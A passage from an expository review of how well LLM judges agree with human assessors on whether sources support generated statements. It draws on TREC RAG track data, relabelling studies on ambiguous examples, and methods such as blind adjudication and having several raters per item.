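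Agreement on sentences was higher in the editing condition, but tau for the rankings was lower. This may be because there were fewer topics, which makes each run's average noisier.

In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) studied judgments of whether retrieved passages were relevant to the topic, rather than judgments of support. They found that help from a model did not seem to increase the correlation with fully manual assessments, and they doubt that paying people to work this way brings any obvious benefit. NIST's *2024 RAG Search Track* page, which publishes the relevance labels, records whether the assessor knew the model's verdict, so later users can set aside the labels made with that knowledge.

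### A third opinion on the disagreements

Thakur and colleagues then sampled about 15 disagreements per topic, 537 in all, and had another person judge them from scratch.

| | Assessors from scratch | Assessors editing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge agreed with GPT-4o | 51% | 52% |
| Independent judge agreed with the assessor | 31% | 37% |
| Independent judge agreed with neither | 18% | 11% |
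| Kappa with GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Kappa with the assessor | −0.03 | 0.07 |

They take this as a sign that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to people. The percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because GPT-4o's label was "partial support" in more than half of the from-scratch disagreements. A judge who always gave that label would have matched GPT-4o on about 55% of them and the assessors on about 29%. Kappa corrects for this, and the independent judge's kappa is still higher with GPT-4o than with the assessors, but at 0.29 that agreement is also fairly weak.

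In the editing condition, the independent judge backed only 37% of assessors' decisions to overrule the label on the screen. This result is more surprising, because an assessor who overrules a label has presumably found something wrong with it.

Nobody re-judged the pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessors had agreed. If the independent judge had confirmed all of those labels in the from-scratch condition, the judge would have agreed with the assessors on 56% + 0.31 × 44%, or about 70% of all pairs, and with GPT-4o on about 78%. These figures are upper limits if the sampled disagreements are typical. Since the two sets of human judgments would match on at most about 70% of pairs, GPT-4o's 56% agreement with the assessors is closer to human performance than it first appears.

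The independent judge was also more lenient than the assessors, labelling half of the disputed pairs fully supported. The assessors had labelled 47% of them unsupported.

Some of the assessors' mistakes were simple oversights. One sentence said that Swift's romance with Joe Jonas was age-appropriate because both were 19. The passage gives both ages and calls the romance "perfectly age-appropriate", but the assessor chose "no support". In another case, an assessor marked a sentence about Harry Styles as fully supported when the passage doesn't support it. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes relied on memory. That would be easy to do when judging dozens of answers on the same topic, often with passages from the same articles.

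GPT-4o made different mistakes. It treated police and security specialists as the same thing, overlooked details at the end of a sentence, and rated passages as partial support when they only shared a theme with the sentence.

Even the corrections are sometimes debatable. According to one sentence, "some partners" reportedly took advantage of Swift's naivety, but the supporting text reports this only about John Mayer. The assessor chose full support and GPT-4o chose partial support. The paper counts GPT-4o as wrong, but a rater who checked every detail, as AIS requires, could well object to the plural "partners".

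### A new judge in 2025

The 2025 track used requests of several sentences instead of short queries, and replaced GPT-4o with GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) gives support scores from both GPT-OSS and NIST's assessors for 55 runs on 17 of these requests.

GPT-OSS gave each of the 55 runs a higher recall than the assessors did, by about 13 points on average. The two still ranked the runs in a fairly similar order: the recall scores imply a tau of about 0.84, close to the year before. The track's organizers call GPT-OSS a reliable substitute for the assessors at the run level.

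For some runs, though, the surrogate was badly off:

| Run | Recall, assessors | Recall, GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|
| nugget-generation | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| lg_nt_q4d12l3_c | 48.4% | 79.3% |

The GPT-OSS scores put the two systems in the right order, but the gap between them is three points instead of 29. A developer who had only these scores would think the two systems supported their answers about equally well. The assessors may have been too strict with the second system, but the track's overview reports no independent re-judging that could settle this.

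### Labels with no clear answer

*Verifying the Verifiers* goes further than the TREC study by allowing for disputes in which neither side is wrong. Four language models labelled the whole collection and explained their verdicts, and at least one model contradicted the original label for 40% of the examples. GPT-4o mini then screened the explanations for completeness, logic and faithfulness, which left 344 disputed examples. Five researchers re-examined these, with two reviewing each example.

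Almost half of the disputes had no clear answer. Among those that did, the models were right in 63% and wrong in 68 cases. The two annotators at first agreed on only 52.4% of the examples, then reviewed many of the mismatches to separate mistakes from real differences of opinion.

| Main source of ambiguity | Share of ambiguous examples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | 37.7% | The statement gives a full name and the source only part of it |
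| Wording | 29.6% | A key term has more than one meaning |
| Background knowledge | 20.1% | The reader has to know that H₂O is water |
| Numbers | 10.1% | The source gives 1000.3 and the statement 1000 |
| Other | 2.5% | |

The AIS raters and experts disagreed about a name when a passage said only "mayer", and AttrScore's annotators and GPT-4o gave different labels in a rounding case, where two salaries were $217 apart. A clearer general definition of support would probably not settle such cases, which need specific rules about names, common knowledge and rounding. Different datasets can reasonably choose different rules.

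Language models also judge ambiguous cases inconsistently. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on 85.3% of the clear cases but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones. In the three most common categories, o1 accepted 81% to 87% of the ambiguous cases when its prompt had no worked examples, but 53% to 60% when its prompt had nine.

The ambiguous examples also help explain why MiniCheck dropped from second place to fifth after the review. It matched the original labels on those examples better than any of the other eight judges in the ranking, with a macro-F1 of 30.9 compared with 9.4 for o1, so part of its earlier lead came from examples without a clear answer. But this comparison is unfair to language models, because an example could enter this set only if a language model had contradicted its label.

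The review has two weaknesses. The annotators saw the model's explanation before deciding whether it was correct, so they may have been anchored much as the TREC assessors were. They also didn't check the 1,405 examples outside the 344 disputes, where the models and the label could both be wrong.

The share of problem labels, about 16%, also doesn't apply to the original datasets, because a language model had discarded about 42% of the statements as unverifiable before the review. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't explain what "this" is. AIS raters would have rejected such a statement at the interpretability stage. The filter was deliberately cautious, so it probably also discarded some usable statements.

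### Two models as annotators

If human labels are this unreliable, an evaluator might use labels from two good language models instead. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* tested this with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, which each labelled 160 AttributionBench examples, 40 from each of four datasets. Both models were prompted to accept a claim only if the evidence supported all of its factual content.

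The two models agreed with each other (kappa of 0.83) more than with the human labels (about 0.47), and their agreement with the labels varied widely by dataset. On Attributed QA, Opus 4.8 matched 93% of the labels and GPT-5.4 matched 88%. On ExpertQA, they matched 58% and 63%, which is not clearly better than guessing given only 40 examples. On answers from AI search engines, the models agreed with each other especially well (kappa of 0.90) but still diverged from the human labels.

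The high agreement between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 does not prove that they are right. If supported and unsupported examples are about equally common, the kappas correspond to roughly 92% agreement between the models and 74% with the human labels. If each model matched 74% of the labels and their disagreements with the labels were independent, the models would agree with each other only about 61% of the time. They must therefore have contradicted mostly the same labels.

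The two models could agree with each other because those labels were wrong or because both models had learned the same biases. Llama 3.1 405B re-judged the TREC disagreements with GPT-4o's prompt and showed a similar pattern. Its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the from-scratch assessors. Ding and colleagues conclude that model labels can serve as supporting evidence only on the easiest dataset, which has short factual answers.

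### Telling a judge's error from a rater's

When a judge and a rater disagree, either may have misread the text. They may also have used different evidence, as when SAFE searches the whole web and the human label relies only on Wikipedia. An agreement score does not distinguish these cases.

Blind adjudication, in which an adjudicator labels the pair without knowing either verdict, is the most direct way to separate the judge's errors from the rater's. Two researchers did this when Nahum and colleagues relabelled parts of TRUE. The sample should include some agreements, because adjudicating only disagreements can't reveal errors that the judge and the rater share.

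Having several raters per item removes most careless mistakes. If each rater makes a mistake on 10% of items and the mistakes are independent, a majority of three is wrong on 2.8% and a majority of five on 0.9%. A 3–2 split also suggests that an example is ambiguous, so a judge that disagrees with the majority there makes a less serious error than one that contradicts all five raters. The TREC assessors gave each pair only one label, so separating their careless mistakes from their considered opinions would require judging the pairs again.

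Written reasons can settle many disputes quickly. Quoting the line about Joe Jonas would have ended that disagreement, and a rater who has to point to supporting text can't easily accept a claim from memory. Google's AIS pilot used written justifications to find common errors. At TREC, GPT-4o gave no reasons because it was prompted to give its label with "no additional information".

A fluent explanation can also persuade an adjudicator that a wrong verdict is right. Adjudicators can reduce this risk by recording their own verdict before they read anyone's reasons.

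Newer benchmarks for LLM judges include some of these precautions. In *Auto-Judge*, Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026) test LLM judges on answers from TREC 2025 and report agreement on labels separately from agreement on rankings. They delay the public release of the human results so that a model is less likely to have trained on them. But they still treat the assessors' verdicts as the truth, so a judge loses points when it correctly disagrees with a careless assessor.
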